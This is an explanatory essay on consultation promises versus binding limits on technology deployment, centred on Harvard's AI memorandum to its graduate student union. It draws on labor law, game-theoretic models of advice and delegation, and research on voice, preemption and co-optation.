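# Consultation promises in place of binding limits on technology deployment

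## What is a consultation promise, and how does it differ from a binding limit?

In a consultation promise, whoever controls a technology agrees to tell the people it affects about a deployment, or to hear their views on it, but keeps the power to decide. A binding limit is a rule, enforceable by someone other than the deployer, that forbids a deployment or sets conditions on it. People who campaign for a limit often get a consultation promise instead, such as advance notice, a committee, an impact study, an advisory board or a published risk report. Such promises are common in labor agreements, environmental impact assessment, corporate stakeholder engagement and the safety frameworks of AI companies, which are published policies on how a company assesses dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. The central question in all four fields is when a consultation promise changes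 what gets deployed, when it only reduces the pressure for a limit, and which features distinguish the two cases in advance.

### The Harvard memorandum

Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* is a nearly pure example of a consultation promise. Harvard drafted the one-page, five-paragraph document during contract talks with a union.

According to the opening paragraph, the union proposed contract language on AI and the university rejected it. Both sides "nevertheless" recognize that AI may affect working conditions and see a benefit in designated forums for discussion. These forums are openly a substitute for the clause the union wanted.

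Under the next paragraph, the university may "implement and utilize AI in its sole discretion", and the union may raise concerns at the existing Union-Management Committee. Harvard (2026) proposed a draft of a full contract in June. Under that draft, the committee has up to seven members from each side and meets once a semester, with extra meetings if both sides agree. The parties also agree not to use the committee for negotiation.

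The parties promise to discuss any use of AI that directly affects members' working conditions, "without restricting the University's use of AI in any way". They also promise to bargain over the effects of that use "to the extent required by the National Labor Relations Act", the federal statute that governs private-sector unions. Harvard already has a legal duty to do that bargaining, so this half of the promise adds nothing to the law, and it would shrink if Congress or the labor board narrowed the duty. The promise to discuss AI use is new, but Harvard would have no duty to announce an AI system beforehand, and the discussion could take place after the system was running.

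Under the memo's last two paragraphs, it would expire with the contract, and the union would withdraw its proposed language on AI. Harvard's draft contract also has a no-strike clause, which is carried over from the previous agreement and is common in American labor contracts. If the union signed both documents, it could not strike over AI until the contract expired, which in the June draft was the end of June 2029.

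The memo is undated and refers only to "the Union", which other records identify as the Harvard Graduate Students Union, Local 5118 of the United Auto Workers (HGSU). HGSU covers about 3,900 student workers, according to Harvard (2026). Its bargaining committee reported in *Bargaining Updates* (2026) that Harvard presented the memo at a July session where the two sides also closed seven contract articles. Harvard dates two of those agreements to 16 July 2026. The memo's file name points to 23 June, but so does the file name of one of the July agreements, so 16 July is the better date.

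As HGSU described it in April, the language Harvard refused was a guarantee of advance notice and "a seat at the table" when AI affects members' jobs, not a ban. In June the union asked for seats on university committees that deal with AI, and by its account Harvard turned that down too. Harvard's offer of a discussion forum gave the union less say than it had requested. HGSU replied that such a forum "is not the same as enforceable protections" and that it was not accepting the memo yet.

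At that session, the union took its AI language out of the article on intellectual property as a sign of good faith. Three weeks earlier, it had said it would not agree to that article without AI protections. The agreed text, Harvard's *Intellectual Property, Scholarly and Research Misconduct* (2026), has no clause on AI. There is only thin evidence that the offer of a forum led to this concession, since the union closed six other articles the same day and said it wanted to focus on wages, benefits and the rights of noncitizen and disabled workers.

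In late November 2026 the two sides still had no contract. The students had been on strike since 27 October and had agreed to mediation, according to Gibson (2026) in *Harvard Academic Workers Call Off Strike*. Ortega Castro (2026) did not include AI in a list of what the union was still seeking, in *Harvard, Graduate Student Union Clash Over Picketing and Mediation Amid Strike*.

Harvard had already used nearly the same wording in its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a draft dated 4 August 2025. A proposal on union access that Harvard (2025) made the same day names Harvard Academic Workers, the union of non-tenure-track lecturers and researchers, so the draft probably went to that union. Its members returned to work in November 2026 after a weeklong strike, also without a contract (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Academic Workers End Strike Without a Contract*, 2026).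 The reuse suggests that Harvard was stating a standing position on AI more than responding to what either union had asked for.

### A scale of rights

Rights over a deployment differ in what the deployer must do and in who holds the decision right, the authority to settle disagreements between the parties. The table orders these rights by how much influence they give over the decision.

| Right | What the deployer must do | Who decides if the parties disagree |
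| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Tell affected people about a deployment, before or after deciding on it | The deployer |
| Information | Hand over documents or data about it, such as vendor contracts | The deployer |
| Consultation | Hear affected people before deciding | The deployer |
| Effects bargaining | Negotiate over the consequences for workers, such as severance or retraining | The employer, as to the deployment itself |
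| Decision bargaining | Negotiate in good faith over the deployment itself, and wait until the talks succeed or fail | The employer, once the talks have failed |
| Consent right | Obtain the other party's agreement | The consulted party, whose refusal stops the deployment |
| Binding limit | Stay within a rule fixed beforehand | A court, arbitrator or regulator, applying the rule |

University contracts cover much of this range. Brown University must notify its postdocs' union of AI policies that affect working conditions and discuss them at regular meetings. At Heartland, a college in Illinois, a committee can demand vendor contracts and make formal recommendations on proposed AI tools. The University of Michigan may not use AI to copy the voice or likeness of a librarian, archivist or curator without that person's written consent. Eastern Illinois University has promised not to cut any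 union position through layoffs as a direct result of generative AI, which restricts the consequences of using AI but not which tools the university can install. The teachers' union AFT (2026) lists all four together as recent "contract wins", from a duty to discuss AI policies to a ban on layoffs.

Harvard's memo doesn't even amount to consultation on this scale, because consultation requires a hearing before the decision. The memo offers discussion at some point, with no duty to give notice, and the effects bargaining that federal law already requires. Older contracts contain the same combination. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020) describes "cooperation clauses" that leave the choice of technology to management and restate the union's statutory right to bargain over its impact. Kresge also found that some early American contracts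 went to the opposite extreme and allowed unions to block new technology.

The deployer has the final say under every right listed above the consent right in the table, but not under the consent right itself. Under those earlier rights, it can go through every step in good faith and then do what it first intended. Decision bargaining is the borderline case because the employer cannot act until the talks have ended. This gives the union a standstill, a period in which the deployment has to wait, and delay can be expensive.

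A right further down the table is not always worth more to the people who hold it. Kresge reports that the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE won 165 days' notice of new technology at Marriott. Five months is long enough to organize, so this right to notice may be worth more than a right to refuse something the employer never planned to do.

The best-known scale of this sort dates from 1969, when Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation at the US housing department, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in a planning journal. Arnstein classed the bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation (a few seats on a board that others control), were degrees of tokenism. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, were degrees of citizen power. Arnstein mainly argued that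 participation changes little unless citizens also gain power, and the column on who decides applies the same idea.

The two scales differ in how they treat motive and in what they put at the top. Arnstein's "manipulation" and "therapy" are partly judgments about officials' intentions, whereas a reader can identify the rights in the table from a contract or statute without knowing anyone's intentions. Arnstein's top rung is citizen control, but a binding limit doesn't require anyone to be in control on the day of the deployment, because the parties or a legislature set the rule earlier and an outsider applies it.

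### Duties about process and duties about results

Lawyers distinguish procedural duties, which govern how someone makes a decision, from substantive duties, which govern what the decision may be. Notice, information, consultation and both forms of bargaining are procedural, and a binding limit is substantive. The standard example of a procedural duty comes from US environmental law, which requires a federal agency to study a project's effects but lets it approve the project anyway. A consent right has elements of both, because the decision-maker only has to ask, but a refusal can block the decision.

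Whether a rule is procedural or substantive does not determine how strict it is. If a court can halt a deployment until the deployer has held the hearings it skipped, the deployer has a strong reason to hold them, and the lost months may end a marginal project. A clause that forbids only "unreasonable" uses of AI is substantive, but it may forbid almost nothing, depending on who judges what is reasonable.

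American labor law makes a similar distinction. Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. It generally may not change these "mandatory" subjects on its own until the two sides agree or reach an impasse, the point at which more bargaining would be futile. The Act does not compel either side to agree, and after a genuine impasse the employer may impose its last offer. The employer may make other business decisions without bargaining over them, but it must still bargain over their effects on workers.

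The Supreme Court addressed the boundary in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). The company, which cleaned nursing homes, ended its contract with a Brooklyn home after a fee dispute and dismissed the workers there without bargaining with the union they had recently voted in. The Court reasoned that employers need not bargain over choices that affect employment only indirectly, such as advertising or financing, but must bargain over rules about layoffs or production quotas, which concern the employment relationship itself. Closing part of a business fits neither category, because it eliminates jobs but depends on whether the business is profitable. The Court held that an employer must bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labor relations and the bargaining process outweighs the burden on the business. A partial closing for purely economic reasons did not meet that test,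 but the company did have to bargain over the closing's effects while bargaining could still make a difference.

In a footnote, the justices declined to say how the test would apply to other decisions, including automation. So the case does not settle whether an employer must bargain over a decision to adopt AI or only over its consequences. Software that scores employees or sets their pace of work looks like a working condition, while dropping a whole service because an AI system has made it unprofitable looks more like the decision in the nursing home case.

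This uncertainty is why the words "sole discretion" might matter to Harvard. Without the memo, HGSU could argue before the labor board that a particular use of AI, such as in grading, is a mandatory subject of bargaining. A union can waive its right to bargain over a subject, and Harvard could cite the memo as proof that HGSU had done so. The union would then have a clear right to discuss AI with Harvard, but would have given up its disputed right to bargain over it. How much Harvard would gain is hard to tell, because the management rights article in its draft contract, also carried over from the last agreement, already reserves grading policies, instructional methods and the choice of who teaches.

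### Enforceable, restrictive, effective

People arguing about consultation promises often treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether the promise is legally enforceable, meaning that a court, arbitrator or regulator can order a remedy if the deployer skips the process. The second is whether it restricts outcomes, so that some deployments would break it however carefully the deployer had listened. The third is whether it actually changes outcomes. A lawyer can answer the first two from the text and the surrounding law. The third requires a comparison with what the deployer would have done without the promise, which nobody can observe directly.

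A consultation promise can be fully enforceable and still restrict only the date on which a technology is deployed. Suppose a hospital's contract with its nurses' union requires sixty days' notice and two meetings before the hospital installs any software that assigns shifts. The hospital installs a system without telling anyone. The union wins at arbitration, and the arbitrator orders the hospital to switch the system off, give notice and hold the meetings. The hospital complies, and on the sixty-first day it switches the same system back on.

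Suppose the director of a town library mentions at a staff meeting that she would like to hear people's views before she buys a chatbot for the enquiry desk. Nobody writes this down. The following week, a librarian tests the chatbot with twenty questions that visitors asked that month, and it gets seven wrong, including one about how to appeal a benefits decision. The director cancels the purchase. No court would have made her hold the meeting or follow the advice. The consultation still changed her decision because she wanted the desk to give right answers, the librarian knew something she did not, and she had not yet signed a contract.

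Whether the union could enforce Harvard's memo is uncertain. The draft contract lets the union take a claimed violation of a "specific provision" of the agreement to arbitration, but the memo leaves open whether it would count as one. By contrast, one memorandum in the American Association of University Professors' *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026), a collection of sample agreements on AI, expressly allows challenges through grievance and arbitration. Even if Harvard's memo did too, the natural remedy for a missed discussion would be to hold it. The memo says it does not restrict Harvard's use of AI. Whether a discussion forum would change anything Harvard does with AI is unknown, since neither union has a contract under which to try one.

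The same questions apply to binding limits. Michigan's rule on synthetic voices is firm, but if the university never meant to clone a librarian's voice, the rule has changed nothing so far. The promise at Eastern Illinois covers layoffs that are a "direct result" of generative AI, but an employer that cuts jobs a year after installing such a tool can blame the budget. The faculty union would then have to prove that the tool caused the layoffs.

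## Why offer consultation rather than a limit, and when can talk alone change a decision?

Under the Eastern Illinois promise, an employer can blame the budget for a layoff, and that weakness is part of the best case for consultation. Whoever writes a limit has to guess what the technology will do and how people will use it. Canadian telecom unions had contract language against layoffs caused by technological change, yet Telus has cut 11,000 Canadian jobs since 2023 and Bell about 8,000. The companies attribute the cuts to new customer service models and operational efficiencies, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is Canadian labour ready for the AI invasion*.

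A limit can also forbid too much. A ban on shift-assigning software, written when the software was bad, would still apply if the software later became fairer than the supervisors who assign shifts. Legislators have the same problem when they delegate a subject to an agency. Bawn (1995), as summarized on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes, described a trade-off between uncertainty about what the agency will do and uncertainty about whether the regulation is the best one. Restricting the agency reduces the first kind of uncertainty but increases the second.

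Consultation requires less foresight than a limit, because a committee that meets every month can discuss a product that nobody had heard of when the contract was signed. Consultation also brings in people who know things the decision-maker doesn't, such as the librarian who tried the chatbot on real questions.

### The dispute in British Columbia

Employers can use the same uncertainty as an excuse. Unions across British Columbia report that employers refuse to bargain over AI because "it's moving too fast", according to Crystal Braunwarth, co-chair of the provincial labour federation's AI committee, whom Phan Nay (2026) interviewed for *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*

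The best-documented case is the British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT), whose faculty and staff association has about 1,800 members. In bargaining that began in October 2025, the association proposed adding AI to the contract's existing language on technological change, with principles to keep adoption from harming employees. It also asked BCIT to set up a joint committee to discuss the technology, disclose AI surveillance and tracking tools, and have a person review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. Chris Hudson, a BCIT vice-president, told Phan Nay that the pace of change made it impractical to agree on contract language, and that BCIT already had an AI council drawn from several levels of the school's leadership. The association dropped the proposals, and the two sides ratified a contract in May 2026.

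Hudson's argument has some force against the first proposal, since a principle against harm is hard to apply to effects nobody has seen. It has little force against the committee, because a standing committee is the usual way to deal with a technology that keeps changing. Disclosing a tracking tool that is already running doesn't require a forecast either. However, the association's president said AI was not a top priority in that round, so the association never tested how firmly BCIT would hold out. The province's teachers also asked for a committee on AI, and their union says the employer refused to discuss it.

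Employers in film and television have agreed to contract terms on AI. Braunwarth also works for Local 891 of the stage and screen union IATSE, which represents about 10,000 artists and technicians. Its contract defines machine learning, generative AI and deep learning, protects members from liability if an AI tool they were told to use breaks copyright law, and requires the employer to consult the union before deploying an AI tool. The contract took effect in 2025, with wording that goes back to other IATSE agreements of 2023, and Braunwarth says that it "holds up" but needs a revamp. Contracts for more than 500 Vancouver animators contain a similar duty to consult, the local news site iNFOnews.ca reported. These contracts disprove the claim that nobody can write AI terms yet, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can write good limits, because their main rule on deployment is itself a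 duty to consult.

The speed of AI can also be a reason to set binding limits. In The Tyee's *Is BC Doing Enough to Protect Workers from AI?* (2025), a union leader named Skidmore called for a "legislative floor" for all workers because AI was changing workplaces faster than the law could respond. The government had received a review panel's recommendations in August 2024 and published them ten months later. The labour ministry said it was "too early" to discuss its plans for AI at work, according to the Asian Pacific Post's reprint of the article.

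An employer worried only about setting a rule too early could accept a temporary one, such as a trial in one department with a review after six months. If the employer refused that too, it would suggest that its real objection was to sharing control.

### A rule for when the decider stops

Suppose a company has a system ready and has listened to the people it will affect. Let V be the company's own gain from deploying the system, as the company sees it after hearing them, and let D be the cost of waiting, meaning the part of that gain that the delay destroys. Let p be the chance of a penalty or backlash for overriding objections, and S its size. The company goes ahead if

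V − D − pS > 0.

With V = 10, D = 2 and no prospect of a penalty, the result is 8 and the company proceeds. The formula leaves out harm to other people, so the company proceeds whether that harm is 1 or 1,000. A company that cares about those people will count some of their losses in V, but a duty to listen does not make a company care about them.

Talk alone can stop the deployment by changing V, the company's gain. If the discussions reveal faults that cut V to 1, the result is −1. Pressure can stop the deployment without changing V. If p = 0.5 and S = 20, the result is 10 − 2 − 10 = −2. With a penalty of 20, the company stops if it thinks the chance of the penalty is at least 40 percent. Talk and pressure can also stop the deployment together when neither would be enough alone. For example, if discussions cut V to 5 and the expected penalty is 4, the result is −1.

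The same arithmetic explains why some companies consult voluntarily. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault that would turn the gain of 10 into a loss of 30. Deploying without talks is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If talks would reliably expose the fault, the company could earn 8 in four cases out of five and cancel the deployment in the fifth, for an average of 6.4, so it would hold them out of self-interest. But if the loss of 30 would fall entirely on others, deploying at once is worth 10 to the company, and talks would only reduce that to 8. Companies therefore have the least reason to consult about harms that fall on outsiders, which are the harms outsiders most want to raise.

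The rule considers only whether to deploy, but many consultations end with a changed design. It also treats p as fixed, although offering consultation might lower p by calming people who would otherwise protest.

### When the decider can believe what it hears

Talk can change V only if the company believes it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of advice between parties whose interests differ. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then acts. The sender loses nothing by sending the message, and nobody can check it, so economists call it "cheap talk".

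A game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest version, known as the uniform-quadratic case. As a consultation example, suppose a hospital is deciding how much human checking its shift software needs, from 0 (none) to 1 (every shift). The best level for the hospital is t. The nurses' union knows t, but the hospital knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The hospital chooses a level y, and its loss is the squared error (y − t)². The union wants somewhat more checking, so its ideal level is t + b. The hospital knows this bias, b.

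Full honesty cannot last. If the hospital believed every report, the union would report t + b and get exactly what it wanted. The hospital would see this coming and stop taking the reports at face value. A vaguer message can survive, however. Suppose the union says only whether t is below or above some cutoff c. After "below", the hospital's best guess is the middle of the lower range, c/2. After "above", it is (1 + c)/2. For the union to be truthful on both sides of the cutoff, it must be indifferent between the two responses when t is exactly c, so its ideal point c + b has to lie halfway between them:

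c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

The cutoff is above zero only if b is less than 1/4. With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the hospital chooses 0.15 or 0.65 depending on the message. Even this crude advice cuts the hospital's average squared error by about 63 percent, from 0.083 with no information to 0.031. With a smaller bias, the union can credibly distinguish more than two ranges. Once b reaches 1/4, no message carries any information, and the hospital ignores the union even when its warning is true, because the union would have given the same warning anyway.

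The model leaves out evidence that the other party can check. The librarian in the earlier example did not ask her director to trust her, since anyone could read the seven wrong answers. A right to test a system or see its error records can therefore make consultation work between parties who distrust each other. The simple version of the model also assumes one adviser, one dimension of disagreement, no penalty for lying, and no later meeting at which a liar would face consequences.

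People in laboratories share more information than such models predict, and Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) set out to explain why in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) tested advice with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. A "worker" knew which of four situations applied, and a "manager" did not. Both preferred the same project in three of the situations and had opposed interests in the fourth. Workers were nearly always truthful when interests matched, but when interests clashed they admitted it or declined to advise in only 2 to 12 percent of cases.

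The experimenters set the chance that managers and workers had shared interests at 75, 60 or 40 percent. Between the highest and lowest levels, the link between the true situation and the message, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.74 to 0.67, but the link between the message and the manager's choice fell from 0.75 to 0.41. Part of that second fall may come from differences between two rounds of the experiment, though within the second round alone the link fell from 0.61 to 0.41. Managers almost always followed messages that pointed to the project they preferred when interests conflicted. When a message pointed to the project workers preferred in those cases, managers followed it about half the time at the highest level of shared interest, and less often at lower levels. At the lowest level, messages still influenced managers' choices, but managers who consulted earned less on average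 than if they had always picked the same safe project.

### Handing over the decision

The party with the right to decide does not always make the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In its model, a superior has probability E of learning which projects are good, and a subordinate has probability e. An informed superior picks her own favorite. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might otherwise choose something worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.5, he gets his way 40 percent of the time without any formal authority. If the superior studies harder and E rises to 0.8, his share falls to 10 percent even if e stays at 0.5.

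The more often a subordinate expects to be overruled, the less he will probably investigate, and a union that expects to be overruled has little reason to pay for its own study of a scheduling system. Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's does better to withhold what he knows. Workers who expect management to automate their jobs might keep quiet about how they do them. A superior who is short of time, however, checks less and approves more. By the same logic, a union committee with a formal veto but no time or technical help may simply approve what the vendor proposes.

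The result applies only loosely to consultation. In the model, the subordinate proposes projects that the superior prefers to having no project, whereas affected people often ask a company to drop a project it already likes.

According to Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, the decider does better to give up the decision altogether than to keep it and ask for advice, provided that the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decider's own uncertainty. If the hospital lets the union choose, the union picks t + b, so with b = 0.1 the squared error is always 0.01, a third of the 0.031 that remains when the hospital decides after asking for advice. Even at b = 0.25, where advice is worthless, the error is 0.063 if the union decides and 0.083 if the hospital decides blind. The hospital should keep the decision and guess only when b exceeds about 0.29.

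This affects the argument from British Columbia. If the range of possible situations doubled, the loss from deciding without the information would quadruple, while the loss from handing over the decision would stay the same. More uncertainty is then a reason to give a better-informed party more than a hearing. But this reasoning holds only if the union knows everything relevant and the hospital knows nothing. With AI, workers may know the job better while the employer and its vendor know the software and the costs, so neither side is clearly the one to trust with the decision.

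Later work narrows the case for delegation. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject*, studied a yes-or-no choice, which is closer to a decision about whether to deploy. If the decider has no information of its own, informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the adviser choose what to learn. An adviser who will make the decision studies what matters to him, but one who has to persuade someone else may learn things useful to both, and then asking for advice works better than delegating. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that sharing control over one of two complementary activities can improve communication about the other. For example, an employer might choose the software and let the union run the training. When the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

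Findings on vetoes show a similar disagreement. Dessein found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict is extreme. In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, Marino (2007) found that a veto does better than full delegation if it deters low-quality proposals and such proposals are common enough. By that reasoning, a consent right over AI systems could be valuable even if nobody ever used it to block one, because the employer would not propose the worst systems.

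All these models are about what is best for the party that starts with the authority, or for its adviser. They leave out any patient or customer who is harmed but takes no part in the discussion. The adviser can talk or withhold information, but cannot strike, sue or call a reporter.

### Procedures that arm one side

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) put that outside pressure at the center of their theory of administrative procedure. Legislators cannot watch every agency or match its expertise. According to Wikisum's summary, *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, much of administrative law exists to help politicians control agencies despite that disadvantage. If an agency must announce its plans, take comments and answer evidence, the groups that legislators care about have time to organize and information to use. If those groups also have standing, the right to bring a case, they can go to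 court. Legislators can influence the result by choosing who gets these advantages, without writing the result into law.

Such procedures affect the decision rule mainly through D and p. A long notice period makes waiting more expensive and gives opponents time to prepare a lawsuit or a strike. The choice of participants matters for the same reason. BCIT's council of school leaders and the joint committee that the union proposed would both discuss AI, but only the joint committee would give the union early information about BCIT's plans.

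Procedures do not always favor the intended group. When the US Medicare program overhauled its physician fees, the agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected cuts than to the doctors the reform was supposed to help. The theory also assumes a legislature above the agency that can punish it when a favored group complains. A company that writes its own consultation policy faces no such threat unless it comes from a law, a contract or an investor. The company can also choose participants who are unlikely to object.

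## Does offering consultation weaken demand for stronger rules?

If a company can lower the chance of a backlash by holding meetings, it gains from them even when it learns nothing. Critics of consultation often assume that meetings have this effect, but the most direct experiments tested whether people stop asking for a law once companies restrain themselves voluntarily. Those results apply only partly to consultation, because voluntary restraint changes what companies do, while a consultation promise commits them only to listen.

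### Voluntary restraint and support for a ban

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) surveyed activists, voters and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental rules. The activists were 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the bird conservation group Audubon Society and 1,722 signers of an online climate petition. The voters were 1,708 American adults. Two surveys of officials drew 923 and 608 responses, more than three-quarters of them from local government.

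Activists and voters read arguments for and against a strict federal rule and said whether they supported it. The rules covered six issues and included bans on selling bluefin tuna and on plastic food packaging. Respondents then imagined that companies had voluntarily taken a weaker step, and answered again. The step varied in how far it went and how many companies took it. For tuna, either all fishing companies or half of them agreed to stay out of either 40 or 20 percent of the fish's waters. Finally, respondents considered the same step with the other level of participation.

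The table gives the average change in activists' support for the strict rule, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each activist answered questions on three issues, and the ranges cover the results for the first, second and third issues.

| Voluntary program | Audubon affiliates | Petition signers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All companies, large step | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| All companies, small step | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
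| Half the companies, large step | −2 to −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, small step | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 |

A modest program that the whole industry joined reduced support for strict rules far more than an ambitious program that only half joined. Part of that gap may exist because Malhotra and colleagues asked the same people about both. When they used only the first program each Audubon affiliate saw, programs covering half the industry cut support by 6 to 8 points. Support among voters and officials also fell after they read about modest programs, and the effect was again strongest when every company joined.

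These experiments did not test consultation. Respondents were also told to suppose that the companies had really taken the steps, so they did not have to judge whether a promise would be kept. Some of the lost support may be reasonable, since a fish with a refuge in 40 percent of its waters has less need of a sales ban. The closest example to a process promise was companies' agreement to label genetically modified food, which is a form of notice. The averages cover all six issues, so they don't isolate the effect of labels.

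If the pattern does extend to consultation, its strength should depend on how much of the problem one promise covers. A union usually bargains with a single employer, whose offer covers every workplace at issue. One AI company's promise doesn't bind its competitors, so it should do less to weaken demand for a law.

### When a company's example raises support for a law

Voluntary action by companies can also strengthen demand for rules. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, reported two studies on politically divisive corporate practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They tested whether a company's change makes a law seem unnecessary or draws attention to a problem that needs one. Announced changes could increase support for legislation, though the effects differed with people's political orientation.

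The two findings may differ because the studies asked about different kinds of laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the companies' own steps, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had just adopted. A voluntary step may therefore weaken support for a stricter rule but strengthen support for a law that makes everyone take the same step. If so, an employer that starts consulting workers about AI would reduce demand for a ban on some uses but increase demand for a legal right to be consulted, though neither study tested this prediction.

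DuPont's handling of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, fits the second effect. In 1988 the company volunteered to stop making them by 1999. In 1990 governments amended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, to phase them out by 2000. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon argues that DuPont's move showed regulators that the change was affordable. DuPont also led in producing substitutes, so it stood to profit from a rule that bound its competitors. AI companies that call for regulation may have a similar motive.

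Consultation might also weaken demand for rules indirectly, by making people trust the company more. Survey results are mixed on whether people who trust companies more are less supportive of AI regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted the industry more were mostly less supportive of both softer and stronger rules, although the result depended on whether the analysis included perceived risk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Its respondents preferred government authority to private authority on average, but Brazilians leaned slightly toward self-regulation. These findings are correlational, and people who dislike regulation may be more inclined to trust companies.

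### How people react to being heard

Psychologists call the chance to state one's views "voice", and they have tested whether people value it even when it has no influence. In the best-known experiment, published in 1990 by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set goals for 179 undergraduates doing a task. Some students gave their opinions before the experimenter chose a goal, some only after the choice was final, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterward still rated it fairer than students with no say did, even though they could not change the goal. Feeling in control explained some, but not all, of the effect of voice on fairness ratings.

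This is the main laboratory evidence that a forum without power can calm people. But the students had made no demands that they could drop, and people who think a meeting was fair may still vote to strike the next day.

Later work supports the general effect but adds conditions. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples in *An integrative framework* and found that fair procedures affect people's reactions more when the outcome is bad for them. So consultation could have its largest effect on the people who lose from a deployment. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also cite earlier findings that satisfaction with a decision depends more on the result, while opinions of the institution that made it depend more on the procedure. A hospital that consults its nurses about scheduling software might keep their goodwill without making them like the software.

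In two laboratory experiments described in *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?*, among people with a confident leader, those who spoke only after a decision had more negative emotions and were more willing to withdraw than those who spoke before it. Among people with an unconfident leader, those who spoke late fared no worse than those who spoke early.

Voice can also backfire. In 1979, Robert Folger, who had brought the term into this research two years earlier, and several colleagues described a "frustration effect," in which people who have had a say can resent a bad outcome more than people who weren't asked. Having a say raises expectations, and the procedure starts to look like a sham if repeated objections change nothing. Folger's group found that voice lost its benefit, and could do harm, when participants learned that their peers also thought the outcome unfair.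 In their 1988 survey of the field, Lind and Tom Tyler considered such reversals rare.

They may be less rare in a union, where members compare experiences for years and officers have a reason to point out each ignored objection. Most voice experiments put strangers together for a single session, so they are better evidence that a first meeting calms people than that a tenth does.

### Co-optation

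Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the classic sociological case study of what happens to organized groups, as opposed to individuals, when a powerful body brings them into its decision-making. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency created in 1933, built dams and ran farm programs in a region where local interests could have blocked it. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing new elements into an organization's leadership or policymaking "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

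Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, which publicly shares responsibility for decisions, from informal co-optation, which shares actual power. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, local farmers' associations got the formal kind and helped administer programs without controlling them. The agricultural colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation, which spoke largely for better-off farmers, got the informal kind. These groups could have threatened the agency, and they gained so much influence that it retreated, to their benefit, from its policy of keeping wide strips of reservoir shoreline in public ownership.

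William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) defines the term more narrowly, in a way that better fits consultation promises. Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, including unions and reform movements. He asked whether each group won acceptance as a legitimate representative of its members, and whether it won new advantages, meaning the substance of what it wanted. The two answers combine to give four outcomes, shown here with the number of groups in each.

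| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Won acceptance | Full response (20) | Co-optation (5) |
| Did not win acceptance | Preemption (6) | Collapse (22) |

Co-optation, in Gamson's sense, means that a challenger is recognized and given a seat but gains little of what it asked for. Gamson counted being consulted as one sign of acceptance, so a consultation promise that leads to no change in deployment fits this definition.

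Co-optation, in which a group won acceptance but no new advantages, was the rarest outcome. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won new advantages, compared with 6 of the 28 that did not win acceptance. This is evidence against the view that groups given a seat are usually co-opted. It does not show that a seat produces results, because strong groups tend to win both acceptance and advantages, and a group sometimes gets its seat only after it has won. Gamson's definition of acceptance also included negotiation and formal recognition, which can give a group more leverage than consultation alone.

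### When preemption leaves the public better off

Gamson uses "preemption" for cases where a challenger gets some of what it wants without gaining a place in decision-making. Economists use the word similarly, for self-regulation that heads off a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models citizens who must pay to organize and lobby. Firms can keep them out of politics by restraining themselves enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost.

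Suppose a law on pollution would be worth B to a group of residents, a campaign for it would cost them K, and the firms' voluntary cuts are worth v. The residents campaign only if

B − v > K.

With B = 10 and K = 4, a campaign that is sure to succeed leaves the residents with 6. If the firms make voluntary cuts worth 7, the law would add only 3, so the residents don't campaign and keep 7, which is more than they would have after winning. The firms gain too, because they avoid a stricter law and keep control over how to make the cuts. If the cuts are worth only 2, the law would add 8, so the residents campaign. In this example, preemption works only when the firms offer at least 6, the amount a successful campaign would leave the residents.

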